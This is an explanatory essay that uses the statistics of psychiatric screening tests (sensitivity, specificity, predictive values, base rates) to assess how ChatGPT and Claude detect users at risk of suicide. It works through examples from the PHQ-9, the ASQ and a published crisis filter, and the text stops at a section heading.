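# Judging how well language models detect users at risk, by the standards used for psychiatric screening tests

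## What is a screening test, and in what sense is a chatbot one?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs built on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce replies to what people type. The companies that run these chatbots now use software to identify users who may be thinking about suicide or self-harm. It sorts users, or their conversations, into those that call for a special response and those that do not, based on what the users write. Medicine has long used screening tests to sort people in this way. In psychiatry, these tests are mostly short questionnaires, and there are established methods for measuring how often they are right. Those methods are the natural starting point for judging chatbots, although chatbots differ from questionnaires in important ways.

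A screening test is a quick test that clinicians give to many people, most of them well, to decide who needs a closer look. *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) describes the usual sequence for depression. A clinician gives a questionnaire to patients not already identified as depressed and counts everyone who reaches a preset score as positive. The clinician then properly evaluates those who test positive and offers treatment where appropriate. Screening first makes sense because the questionnaire takes minutes and the evaluation takes much longer.

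Diagnosis is the closer look that follows a positive screening result. A high score on a depression questionnaire means only that the person reported a lot of symptoms; it takes an interview to establish whether they meet the criteria for major depression. Prediction differs from both screening and diagnosis because it concerns an event that has not happened yet. A test may be good at finding people who have suicidal thoughts today but much worse at finding those who will attempt suicide next month, so readers can infer little about its accuracy at one task from its accuracy at the other.

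### Counting right and wrong answers

To measure a screening test, researchers give it to a group of people and separately establish, by the best method they have, who in the group has the condition. They call the condition they are looking for the target condition, the test under evaluation the index test, and the best available method the reference standard. Each person then falls into one of four boxes. Suppose that 1,000 people take a depression questionnaire and that 100 of them have major depression:

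| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 85 (true positives) | 135 (false positives) | 220 |
| Test does not flag the person | 15 (false negatives) | 765 (true negatives) | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 765 of 900, which is also 85%. Both are calculated within a column, so they describe the test's results among people who are known to have the condition or known not to have it.

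A clinician knows the test result but not whether the person has the condition, and so needs the rows of the table. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 85 of 220, or 39%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, here 765 of 780, or 98%. So a test that is right about 85% of depressed people and 85% of well people still produces more false alarms than true ones. The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because declaring all 1,000 people well, untested, would be right for 90% of them.

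The predictive values depend on the base rate, the share of the tested group that has the condition, which is 10% here. If p stands for the base rate, then

PPV = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

Clinicians sometimes prefer a shortcut, the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). It measures how many times more common a positive result is among people with the condition than among people without it. In the example, it is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. Multiplying the odds of depression before the test, 1 to 9, by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result, about 5.7 to 9, which is the same 39% probability.

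The accuracy figures in the example belong to a real instrument, the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), the most common depression screen in general practice. A patient rates from 0 to 3 how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, so totals run from 0 to 27. The standard threshold, the score at which a clinician counts the result as positive, is 10. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled 100 studies and estimated sensitivity and specificity at every threshold from 5 to 15. Some of their estimates, applied to the same 1,000 people, come out as follows:

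| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Depressed people missed | Well people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 53% | 2 | 423 | 19% |
| 8 | 92% | 74% | 8 | 234 | 28% |
| 10 | 85% | 85% | 15 | 135 | 39% |
| 12 | 75% | 90% | 25 | 90 | 45% |
| 15 | 52% | 96% | 48 | 36 | 59% |

The questionnaire is the same in every row, and moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. A sensitivity figure is therefore almost meaningless without the matching specificity, and vice versa. For example, a test that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

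Researchers often summarize a test's performance across all thresholds by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of people without the condition whom the test flags. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect test 1. Negeri and colleagues reported an area of 0.90 for the PHQ-9. The area is useful for comparing instruments, but it doesn't reflect the threshold used in practice, so readers can't work out from it how many people the test will miss.

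### How psychiatrists validate a questionnaire

The "85% and 85%" figures come from a review by Negeri and colleagues. In each study they accepted, adults filled in the PHQ-9 and had a diagnostic interview within two weeks of it. The limit matches the diagnostic criteria, which concern symptoms in the previous two weeks. The reviewers left out people from psychiatric settings and people recruited because of known depressive symptoms, since screening is meant to find unrecognised cases. That left 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression.

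The threshold of 10 dates from the first PHQ-9 study, which had 580 participants, only 41 of whom had major depression. In small studies, researchers are prone to try every threshold and report the one that happened to work best. Levis and colleagues saw signs of this in an earlier meta-analysis, where sensitivity appeared to rise over some ranges as the threshold rose. That cannot happen in a fixed group of people, because a higher threshold never flags more of them. Different studies had probably published results for different thresholds, choosing those at which the test performed well. So Levis and colleagues asked the original researchers for each participant's data and calculated results for every threshold in every study, at first for 58 studies with 17,357 people. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, which draws on the later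 set of 100 studies, reports that the "optimal" threshold ranged from 3 to 18 depending on the study, and that the median study had just 28 people with major depression. A company that tunes a classifier on a few dozen clear cases and reports its accuracy on the same cases would be making the same mistake.

The PHQ-9's measured sensitivity also depended on the reference standard. At the same threshold of 10, its sensitivity was 85% against semistructured interviews, in which a trained clinician uses judgement and closely follows the normal diagnostic procedure. It was 74% against the MINI, a brief scripted interview, and 64% against other fully scripted interviews, which people without clinical training can read out. Negeri and colleagues attribute the gap to the scripted interviews, which label a substantial number of people depressed who are not. When the PHQ-9 correctly scores these people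 below the threshold, they are counted as missed cases.

Some of the 100 studies included people who already had a diagnosis or were in treatment. When Negeri and colleagues kept only participants confirmed to be undiagnosed and untreated, sensitivity did not change and specificity rose from 85% to 89%. Many chatbot users are also already in care, and a company that sees only the conversation often cannot tell which users these are.

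Measuring a test's accuracy, however well, does not show whether screening helps people. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening for depression, but its Canadian counterpart and the UK National Screening Committee do not. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial that had compared screening, using the PHQ-9 or its eight-item version, with no screening. It showed no benefit, but each intervention group had fewer than 40 patients who screened positive, too few to settle the question.

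The best-known short instrument for suicide risk is the ASQ, introduced in *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* by Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues (2012). They wanted the smallest set of questions that would identify suicidal young people in a busy emergency department. They recruited 524 patients aged 10 to 21 at three American children's hospitals, 344 with a medical or surgical complaint and 180 with a psychiatric one. Each patient answered 17 candidate questions and then the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire, which has 15 or 30 items, depending on age, about how often the person has various suicidal thoughts. The questionnaire served as the reference standard, and by its rules 98 of the 524 patients were at elevated risk.

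The analysis narrowed the test to four questions. They ask about a recent wish to be dead, recent thoughts that the patient or the family would be better off if the patient were dead, thoughts in the past week of killing oneself, and any past suicide attempt. A single "yes" makes the result positive. The four questions caught 95 of the 98 patients at risk and wrongly flagged 53 of the other 426, for a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6%. A two-question version would have raised fewer false alarms but missed 10 patients instead of 3. A six-question version would have missed 2 but raised more false alarms.

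In the study by Horowitz and colleagues, the same four questions, asked at the same three sites, had quite different error rates among psychiatric and medical patients. Among the psychiatric patients, 82 of 115 positive results were correct (71%), compared with 13 of 33 (39%) among the medical patients. Specificity was 66% for the psychiatric patients and 94% for the medical patients. The researchers did not report a PPV for the whole sample because suicide risk was much more common among the psychiatric patients.

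The 96.9% deserves some caution. Only 14 medical patients were at risk, so the sensitivity in that group (13 of 14) has a confidence interval from 66% to nearly 100%. The researchers used the same patients to choose the four questions and to measure their accuracy, with no separate group to check the result. Sensitivity was also lower in Black participants than in others. The reference standard was a second self-report, given to the same research assistant in the same sitting, rather than an interview by a psychiatrist. A patient who hid suicidal thoughts when answering the four questions would probably have hidden them on the longer form too, and the study would then have counted that patient as a true negative.

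Horowitz and colleagues also did not follow patients after they left, so their study tested detection, not prediction. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* reports that a study of 15,003 young people found the ASQ had a sensitivity of 77% for a later return to the emergency department for a suicide-related reason. A subsequent study in the same department found 67%. Both figures are well below the 97% that Horowitz and colleagues found for detection, though the wording of the questions was the same. Hospitals have meanwhile adopted the ASQ on a large scale. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* reports that one medical centre in the southeastern United States carried out 76,924 ASQ screenings in a year. Most of them were of adults, for whom a 2020 validation study had found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 89%.

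A third instrument, the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), grades the suicidal thinking that the ASQ records as yes or no. Its five levels are a wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent, and intent with a plan. It rates behaviour separately, and distinguishes actual attempts from interrupted and aborted ones and from self-injury without suicidal intent. *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011) tested it in three studies, of 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide, 312 adolescents with depression and 237 adults in emergency departments for psychiatric reasons. In the group of 124, an independent panel of suicide experts, who did not know how others had classified the events, supplied one of the reference standards for suicidal behaviour. Participants whose worst-ever thoughts had included intent were more likely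 than other participants to attempt suicide during the study. A test for "suicidal thoughts" could reasonably be designed to detect any of the five levels, and its sensitivity would be different for each.

### Which part of a chatbot is the test?

The index test in the PHQ-9 is clearly its nine questions and a threshold. With a chatbot, at least four things could be the index test. The company may run a separate classifier, a program whose only job is to label text. The language model that writes the replies may itself detect that a user is in danger and change what it writes. Company employees may read flagged conversations. Or an evaluator may treat the whole chain, from the user's message to whatever finally happens, as a single test. These can have very different accuracy within the same product.

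Anthropic, which makes Claude, described two of these layers in a post from around the end of 2025. One is a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai. When it flags one, a banner points the user to a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or other resources for their country. These come from a directory covering more than 170 countries, maintained by the crisis-support company ThroughLine. The other layer is Claude's own behaviour. Anthropic trains the model to respond with care to people who express suicidal thoughts and to direct them to human help. It also adds guidance to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The evaluation scores in the post cover Claude's replies, so they don't measure the classifier's accuracy.

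The classifier's target is also broader than a psychiatrist's would be. Anthropic says it flags both potential suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. If the target condition were "this user is suicidal", flagging a novelist writing such a scene would be a false positive. But Anthropic describes the target roughly as "a moment when further resources could be beneficial", and by that standard the same flag may be correct. This modest aim is consistent with Anthropic's written protocol on suicide and self-harm, which states that Claude is not intended to provide diagnoses.

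Anthropic has since changed what happens after a flag. By May 2026, its help pages listed the helplines and also a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments when suicidal thoughts come up. Anthropic credited the guidance to ThroughLine and a second organisation, Koko. According to the help pages, crisis resources may appear in a banner or in Claude's own responses.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which began rolling out on 7 May 2026, has more steps, some of them carried out by people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user nominates one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that appears to be a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team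 of specially trained people reviews the situation, aiming to do so in under an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in, but includes no transcript.

OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, as it stood in August 2026, refers to talk of suicide, whereas the launch post referred to self-harm. It also states explicitly that a user who receives no notice can assume that no conversation has gone to human review under the feature. The feature covers only personal accounts, not business or school workspaces.

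The two designs combine their parts in opposite ways. Trusted Contact sends a message only if the software flags a user and reviewers uphold the flag. Suppose that 100 of the same 1,000 people are at risk of suicide, and that the software flags 85 of them and 135 of the 900 others. Suppose also that reviewers uphold 80% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones. (These rates are illustrative; OpenAI's launch post gives none.) Messages then go to the contacts of 68 people who are at risk and 27 who are not. Compared with the software alone, specificity rises from 85% to 97% and the PPV from 39% to 72%, but sensitivity falls from 85% to 68%. Reviewers can discard false alarms, but they cannot recover the 15 people at risk whom the software never flagged, because they never see those conversations.

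On Claude.ai, by contrast, a user may get helpline details if either the classifier or the model detects risk. If the classifier does as well as the software above, and the model also responds to 9 of the 15 at-risk people the classifier missed and 60 of the 765 well people it had not flagged, sensitivity rises to 94% and specificity drops to 78%. The actual effect of adding the model would depend on whether the two make the same mistakes, which is quite possible because both work from the same text. In either product, a figure for one component is a poor guide to what happens to users, and a study of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" that sends messages straight to the underlying model does not test the banner or the reviewers.

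Researchers who test chatbots from outside usually see only the replies. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) treats studies of replies as evidence about detection, because a chatbot cannot respond appropriately to a risk it has not recognised. A reply that addresses the user's suicidal thoughts does show that the model detected them. But a bad reply may mean that the model missed the danger, or that it recognised the danger and handled it badly, and the reply alone often doesn't show which.

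After a positive PHQ-9 or ASQ, a clinician is supposed to examine the person. OpenAI's reviewers examine a conversation instead, and the person who finally talks to the user is a friend or relative who has not read it. After Anthropic's banner appears, the user decides whether to seek further evaluation. Both systems carry out the sorting step of screening but leave most of the follow-up to people who are not clinicians.

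### Where the comparison with a questionnaire breaks down

Everyone who takes the ASQ is asked the same four questions, whereas chatbot users have usually come for something else and are not asked any screening questions. Horowitz and colleagues note that people who visit a doctor with physical complaints seldom mention suicidal thoughts unless someone asks directly. The 14 at-risk medical patients in their study had come in with complaints such as headaches, abdominal pain or an injured ankle, and without the questions the staff might well have sent them home without detecting the risk. The ASQ also counts a patient who declines to answer a question as positive. To software that reads conversations, however, a user who never mentions suicide looks the same as one who has no suicidal thoughts. Its sensitivity can therefore mean the share it flags of all suicidal users or only of those who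 write something suicidal, and the second figure will nearly always be higher.

A chatbot could ask the user questions. Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, among other behaviours, in longer test conversations. But the model's replies then help determine how much the user discloses, so two models that read text equally well may have different evidence to judge. A paper questionnaire influences the answers only through its fixed wording.

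The PHQ-9 gives one score on one day, whereas software in a chatbot runs for as long as the person keeps writing, and the evidence may arrive in pieces. Anthropic observes that a user in distress might not share thoughts of self-harm right away, so the need for caution may only become clear over a long conversation. Zuromski and colleagues write that language models have done reasonably well at finding suicide risk in fixed collections of text, such as social media posts and clinical notes, but that in a live chat the system has to decide from incomplete information, over many turns and possibly over weeks or months. They describe research on real-time detection inside deployed consumer chatbots as "virtually nonexistent".

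False alarms also accumulate over repeated conversations. Suppose a classifier has a specificity of 99% for each conversation, and a user who is never at risk has 100 conversations in a year. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. They will not be fully independent, because the novelist will set off the classifier repeatedly while most people never do, so fewer users would have false alarms but those users would have more of them. A specificity of 99% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a message, a conversation or a person, and over what period. Timing also matters, because a flag on the fortieth message counts as a true positive even if the user needed help at the thirtieth.

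Finally, the PHQ-9 has not changed since researchers published it in 2001. Negeri and colleagues could pool 100 studies from nearly two decades only because all the studies used the same nine questions, and any clinician can read those questions and the threshold. A chatbot company can replace the model, retrain the classifier or move the threshold at any time, and users and outside researchers may have no way of knowing. Anthropic's test scores for long conversations about suicide and self-harm changed a good deal between one Claude model and a later one. OpenAI's description of what triggers a Trusted Contact alert changed from "self-harm" in May 2026 to "suicide" by August. OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether the monitoring software also changed, so a sensitivity measured in May may not hold in August.

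## What does rarity do to the meaning of an alarm?

In the PHQ-9 example, 10% of the people tested had depression, and 39% of the positive results were correct. Far fewer chatbot users show signs of suicidal planning in any given week. If depression were that rare, say in 0.15% of the people tested, fewer than 1% of the positive results would be correct, even with the same sensitivity and specificity of 85%.

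### The argument from base rates

The relationship behind this is Bayes' rule, and it takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be the base rate. The share of all tested people who have the condition and whom the test flags is p × sensitivity. That share also equals the proportion of people the test flags, multiplied by the PPV, because the PPV is the part of the flagged group that has the condition. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing gives

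PPV = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (proportion of people the test flags).

The test correctly flags p × sensitivity of the group and wrongly flags (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Their sum is the bottom of the fraction, which yields the PPV formula used earlier for the PHQ-9. As the condition becomes rarer, the correct flags shrink in proportion, but the wrong ones hardly change, since nearly everyone was well to begin with. Correct flags outnumber wrong ones only if

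p × sensitivity > (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

At a base rate of 0.15%, even a test that catches every case needs a specificity above 99.85% to meet this condition.

This argument has been in the psychology literature since the 1950s. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), Meehl and Rosen held that a test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They found most of the tests in the clinical literature difficult or impossible to evaluate by that standard, partly because "base rates are virtually never reported". Rosen had already made the point in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), which used suicide as an example of the limits on predicting any infrequent event.

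The PHQ-9 does not meet this standard at its usual threshold of 10. It classifies 850 of the 1,000 people in the example correctly, whereas declaring everyone well classifies 900 correctly. Raising the threshold to 15 increases the questionnaire's correct decisions to 916, but it then misses almost half of the depressed people. A test beats the rule "nobody has it" exactly when more than half of its positive results are correct, which means a PPV above 50%. The PHQ-9's PPV is below 50% at a threshold of 10 and above 50% at 15.

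Meehl and Rosen's standard, in this simple form, treats all errors as equally bad. Most people would say that missing a suicidal patient is worse than asking a well one some unnecessary questions, so a test can fail the standard and still be worth using. But the standard does show that accuracy means little when a condition is rare, because a program that never flags anyone would be 99.85% accurate at a base rate of 0.15%.

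### How common are the signs in ChatGPT conversations?

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that in any given week about this share of active users write something that points explicitly to possible plans or intent to kill themselves. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, a broader category. For possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, so adding the percentages would count some cases more than once.

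A small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million. This rate counts user-weeks (one user's activity in one week), so it doesn't show how many different people are involved over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of suicidal intent every week, but it could approach 7.8% if they were different users each week.

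In a footnote, OpenAI describes the base-rate problem in machine-learning terms, with "precision" for PPV and "recall" for sensitivity. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose such a test had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 sick people and about 1,000 healthy ones, for a PPV of 9%.

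These rates are now more than a year old. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new rates. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) called the high-risk cases rare, again without a number. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be an obvious place for updated rates.

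### What a 99% accurate filter would do

OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its detection system alongside these rates. Verily Life Sciences, a health technology company, published both figures for its own filter, a language model instructed to detect mental health crises in a message and sort them by type. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health*, tested the filter on 1,800 messages that language models had written for the test. Half expressed a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or abuse, and half concerned ordinary health matters such as appointments and insurance. Two clinicians labelled every message, and their labels served as the reference standard. Verily funded the study and employed most of the researchers.

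The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 others, for a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992. Its PPV on these messages was 99%, but that figure depends on the researchers' choice to use equal numbers of crisis and non-crisis messages.

Suppose the filter had the same accuracy for ChatGPT users, and that 0.15% of them were at risk in a given week. In a million user-weeks, 1,500 would involve a user at risk and 998,500 would not. The filter would correctly flag 1,485 of the 1,500 and wrongly flag 7,988 of the rest. Its PPV would be 1,485 ÷ 9,473, or about 16%. At the 0.07% that OpenAI estimated for psychosis or mania, the PPV would be about 8%.

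The filter would fail badly by Meehl and Rosen's standard, because it would make 8,003 errors per million user-weeks, while a program that never flagged anyone would make 1,500. But that program would miss everyone at risk, and the filter would miss only 15 of the 1,500.

Nelson and colleagues also ran the filter on 794 messages from a public dataset compiled by NVIDIA, half of them crises according to the clinicians' corrected labels. Sensitivity was nearly the same, at 0.982, but specificity fell to 0.859, a drop related to the choice of test messages. At those rates, a million user-weeks would produce 1,473 correct flags and about 140,800 false ones, for a PPV of about 1%. The fall in specificity from 99% to 86% therefore multiplies the false alarms by almost eighteen.

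For comparison, the researchers tested a moderation model that OpenAI offers to developers, which is not necessarily what the company runs inside ChatGPT. On Verily's messages it had a specificity of 0.999 but a sensitivity of only 0.419. Nelson and colleagues projected the PPV of both systems at base rates down to 0.5%, more than three times OpenAI's weekly figure. The last row below extends their calculation to 0.15%:

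| Base rate | Verily's filter, Verily's messages | Verily's filter, NVIDIA's messages | OpenAI's moderation model, Verily's messages | OpenAI's moderation model, NVIDIA's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as tested) | 99% | 88% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 5% | 87% | 27% | 96% | 31% |
| 2% | 72% | 12% | 90% | 15% |
| 1% | 56% | 7% | 81% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 38% | 3% | 68% | 4% |
| 0.15% | 16% | 1% | 39% | 1% |

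On Verily's messages at the lowest base rate, an alarm from OpenAI's model is more than twice as likely to be correct as one from Verily's filter, but OpenAI's model misses 58% of the crises. A high PPV therefore doesn't prove that a detector is good, since a company can raise it by flagging only the most blatant cases.

The 16% is also much less certain than it looks, because it rests on only seven false alarms among 900 messages. Nelson and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for specificity of 98.4% to 99.6%. At a base rate of 0.15%, that range alone puts the PPV between 9% and 27%. Even a test that raised no false alarms in 900 messages could have a false alarm rate of up to about 0.33%, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of messages), and its PPV could then be as low as 31%. To show with the same confidence that specificity exceeds 99.85%, researchers would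 need to test around 2,000 non-crisis messages without a false alarm.

Applying these results to users is only illustrative, because Nelson and colleagues measured accuracy on single messages. The filter's PPV is lower when calculated per message. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05% of messages, it would be about 6% with the filter's accuracy on Verily's messages, and well below 1% with its accuracy on NVIDIA's. False alarms also accumulate over a user's messages, as they do over conversations, so a filter would have to score considerably higher than 99.2% on single messages to reach 99.2% on user-weeks.

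### The base rate is itself a measurement

The calculations above use 0.15% as the true rate. But OpenAI could only have found that figure by running some kind of detection on its users' conversations, and that detection also makes mistakes. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a condition is, and worked out how to correct it.

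The correction uses the same two sources of flags as Bayes' rule. If a is the observed share of people whom the test flags, then

a = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true rate:

p = (a + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that OpenAI's 0.15% was the share of users its system flagged, and that the system had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.999. The true rate would then be (0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.99 − 0.001), or about 0.05%. Two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms, even though the system would correctly classify 999 of every 1,000 users not at risk.

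Low sensitivity has the opposite effect, because users whom the system misses are absent from the count. The following true rates would all produce an observed rate of 0.15%:

| Specificity | True rate if sensitivity is 99% | True rate if sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 99.95% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% |

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.05% is 400,000 people and 0.30% is 2.4 million. In the bottom row nobody is at risk, so every flag is a false alarm.

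Putting the accuracy of Verily's filter into the formula gives a true rate of about −0.7%, which is impossible. According to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a negative estimate is inconsistent with the assumed accuracy. If OpenAI's 0.15% is a plain count of flagged users, the system that produced it must have had a specificity of about 99.85% or better, since a less specific one would have flagged more people than that by mistake alone. This inference fails if OpenAI had people check a sample or adjusted the count in some other way. The company did not describe the calculation in its October 2025 post.

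OpenAI did warn that the estimates might "change materially" as its definitions and methods developed, and that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on the numbers. By the formula, if engineers improved the system's specificity from 99.9% to 99.95% while the true rate stayed at 0.05%, the observed rate would fall from 0.15% to 0.10%. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that suicidal planning among users had fallen by a third, when it had not changed. Any rates in the 2027 report will be hard to compare with those of 2025 unless OpenAI also publishes the accuracy of both measurements.

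### Adding a second stage

When a test has a low PPV, doctors usually give a second test to the people who tested positive, a group in which the condition is no longer rare. Among the users flagged by Verily's filter, the base rate is 16%, about a hundred times the rate among all users.

If human reviewers with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 read the flagged conversations, they would uphold about 1,411 of the 1,485 correct flags and 399 of the 7,988 false ones. This would raise the PPV from 16% to about 78% and lower the sensitivity of the whole process from 0.99 to 0.94. The PPV after review would be much lower if the filter were less specific. With the accuracy that Verily's filter had on NVIDIA's messages, it would be about 17%.

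This calculation assumes that a conversation that misled the filter is no more likely than any other to mislead a reviewer. But both stages rely on the same text, and song lyrics, dark jokes and first-person fiction can mislead a person as well as a program. The reviewers also see only the conversations that already looked alarming. If they dismissed 80% of the false alarms instead of 95%, the PPV after review would be 47%.

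Review might not improve the PPV at all, even if the reviewers do well in testing. A company might test them on a random sample of conversations from users who are not at risk, and find that they wrongly judge 5% of those users to be at risk. In a million user-weeks, 5% of such users is nearly 50,000 people, several times the 7,988 whom the filter wrongly flags. The reviewers could therefore uphold all of the filter's false alarms and still score 95% on the random sample. To know what its reviewers contribute, the company has to measure their accuracy on flagged conversations.

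An accuracy of 95% may be optimistic for human reviewers. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's responses to conversations about mental health were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Rating a response is a different task from deciding whether a user is at risk, so these figures do not measure reviewers' accuracy, but they suggest that experts reading the same conversation will often disagree.

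A second stage helps most when it brings in new evidence. A clinician who asks a patient directly about suicidal thoughts learns things that were not in the questionnaire. Earlier conversations could give a chatbot new evidence too. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use for a limited time to guide its replies in later conversations. The company reported that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in simulated suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. Earlier context can correct a misreading, but if a note records a false alarm as a fact, the error can carry over into the next judgement, which is no longer independent of the first. OpenAI's evaluators gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

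The number of flags also makes human review difficult. At 9,473 flags per million user-weeks, 800 million users would generate about 7.6 million flags a week. If each flag took five minutes to review, the work would require nearly 16,000 full-time reviewers. A feature such as Trusted Contact needs far fewer reviewers because it covers only users who have signed up and conversations that appear to raise a serious concern. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

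A company with few reviewers can raise the threshold of the first stage. Software that performed as OpenAI's moderation model did on Verily's messages would send reviewers about 1,600 user-weeks per million instead of 9,473, but it would fail to flag 872 of the 1,500 users at risk. The size of the review team can therefore determine the sensitivity of the whole system.

### What happened when medicine tried to predict suicide

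Psychiatrists met the same problem when they tried to predict which patients would kill themselves. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (Pokorny, 1983) reported on 4,800 patients consecutively admitted to the psychiatric ward of a Veterans Administration hospital. The researchers rated them on a wide range of instruments, including most of those previously linked to suicide. Many items correlated substantially with later suicides or attempts, but every effort to use them to identify the particular patients who would die by suicide or attempt it failed.

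More data and better statistics did not remove the difficulty. Kessler and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Suicides After Psychiatric Hospitalization in US Army Soldiers*, applied methods from artificial intelligence research to military personnel records to identify the 5% of psychiatric admissions at highest risk. The risk in this group was 22 times that of the others, yet only 36 of its 2,689 admissions ended in suicide, a PPV of 1.3%. Nearly half of all the suicides occurred among the 51,080 admissions the model had rated low risk. Overall, roughly 0.13% of the admissions ended in suicide, which is close to OpenAI's weekly rate for signs of suicidal planning.

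*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) found the same pattern across the published models. Most scored well on overall measures of accuracy, but most had a PPV of 1% or lower for deaths by suicide.

Chatbot companies have an easier task in one respect, because they are looking for something a user has already written, whereas these models had to predict an event. The positive likelihood ratio, which allows a rough comparison, was about 11 for Kessler and colleagues' model. For Verily's filter, it was about 124 on Verily's messages but only about 7 on NVIDIA's. An explicit statement of intent is far stronger evidence than a patient's history, if the software can distinguish it from similar text.

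George E. Murphy, writing about the prediction of suicide, accepted that any method would select many people who were never going to kill themselves. He pointed out that clinicians are mostly concerned with detecting risk, and that effective treatment of the psychiatric illnesses closely related to suicide can prevent some deaths without anyone predicting which ones. He also noted that prevention generates no data. A patient whom treatment saved from suicide counts as a false positive in a study of prediction. If a system prompts effective help, its measured PPV will therefore understate how often its alarms were justified, though nobody can say by how much.

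A low PPV may still be acceptable if the condition is serious and the response to an alarm imposes little burden. At a PPV of 16%, a user flagged by Verily's filter is about a hundred times as likely to be at risk as the average user. If the response is a banner with a helpline number, about 0.8% of the users who are not at risk would see one in a given week, and most of them could ignore it. Nelson and colleagues similarly argue that more false alarms in health care may be acceptable if fewer crises are missed. But they conclude that the number of false alarms rules out fully autonomous use, and that people should review the alerts.

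The reply is weaker when specificity is poor. If the filter were as accurate as it was on NVIDIA's messages, one in seven users who are not at risk would see the banner each week, and users might soon stop reading it. The strength of the reply also depends on what a company does with the alarm, because how high the PPV has to be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the company telephoned a relative after every alarm, even at a PPV of 16% about five in six of those calls would concern someone who was not at risk.

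## At risk of what, and who decides whether the model was right?

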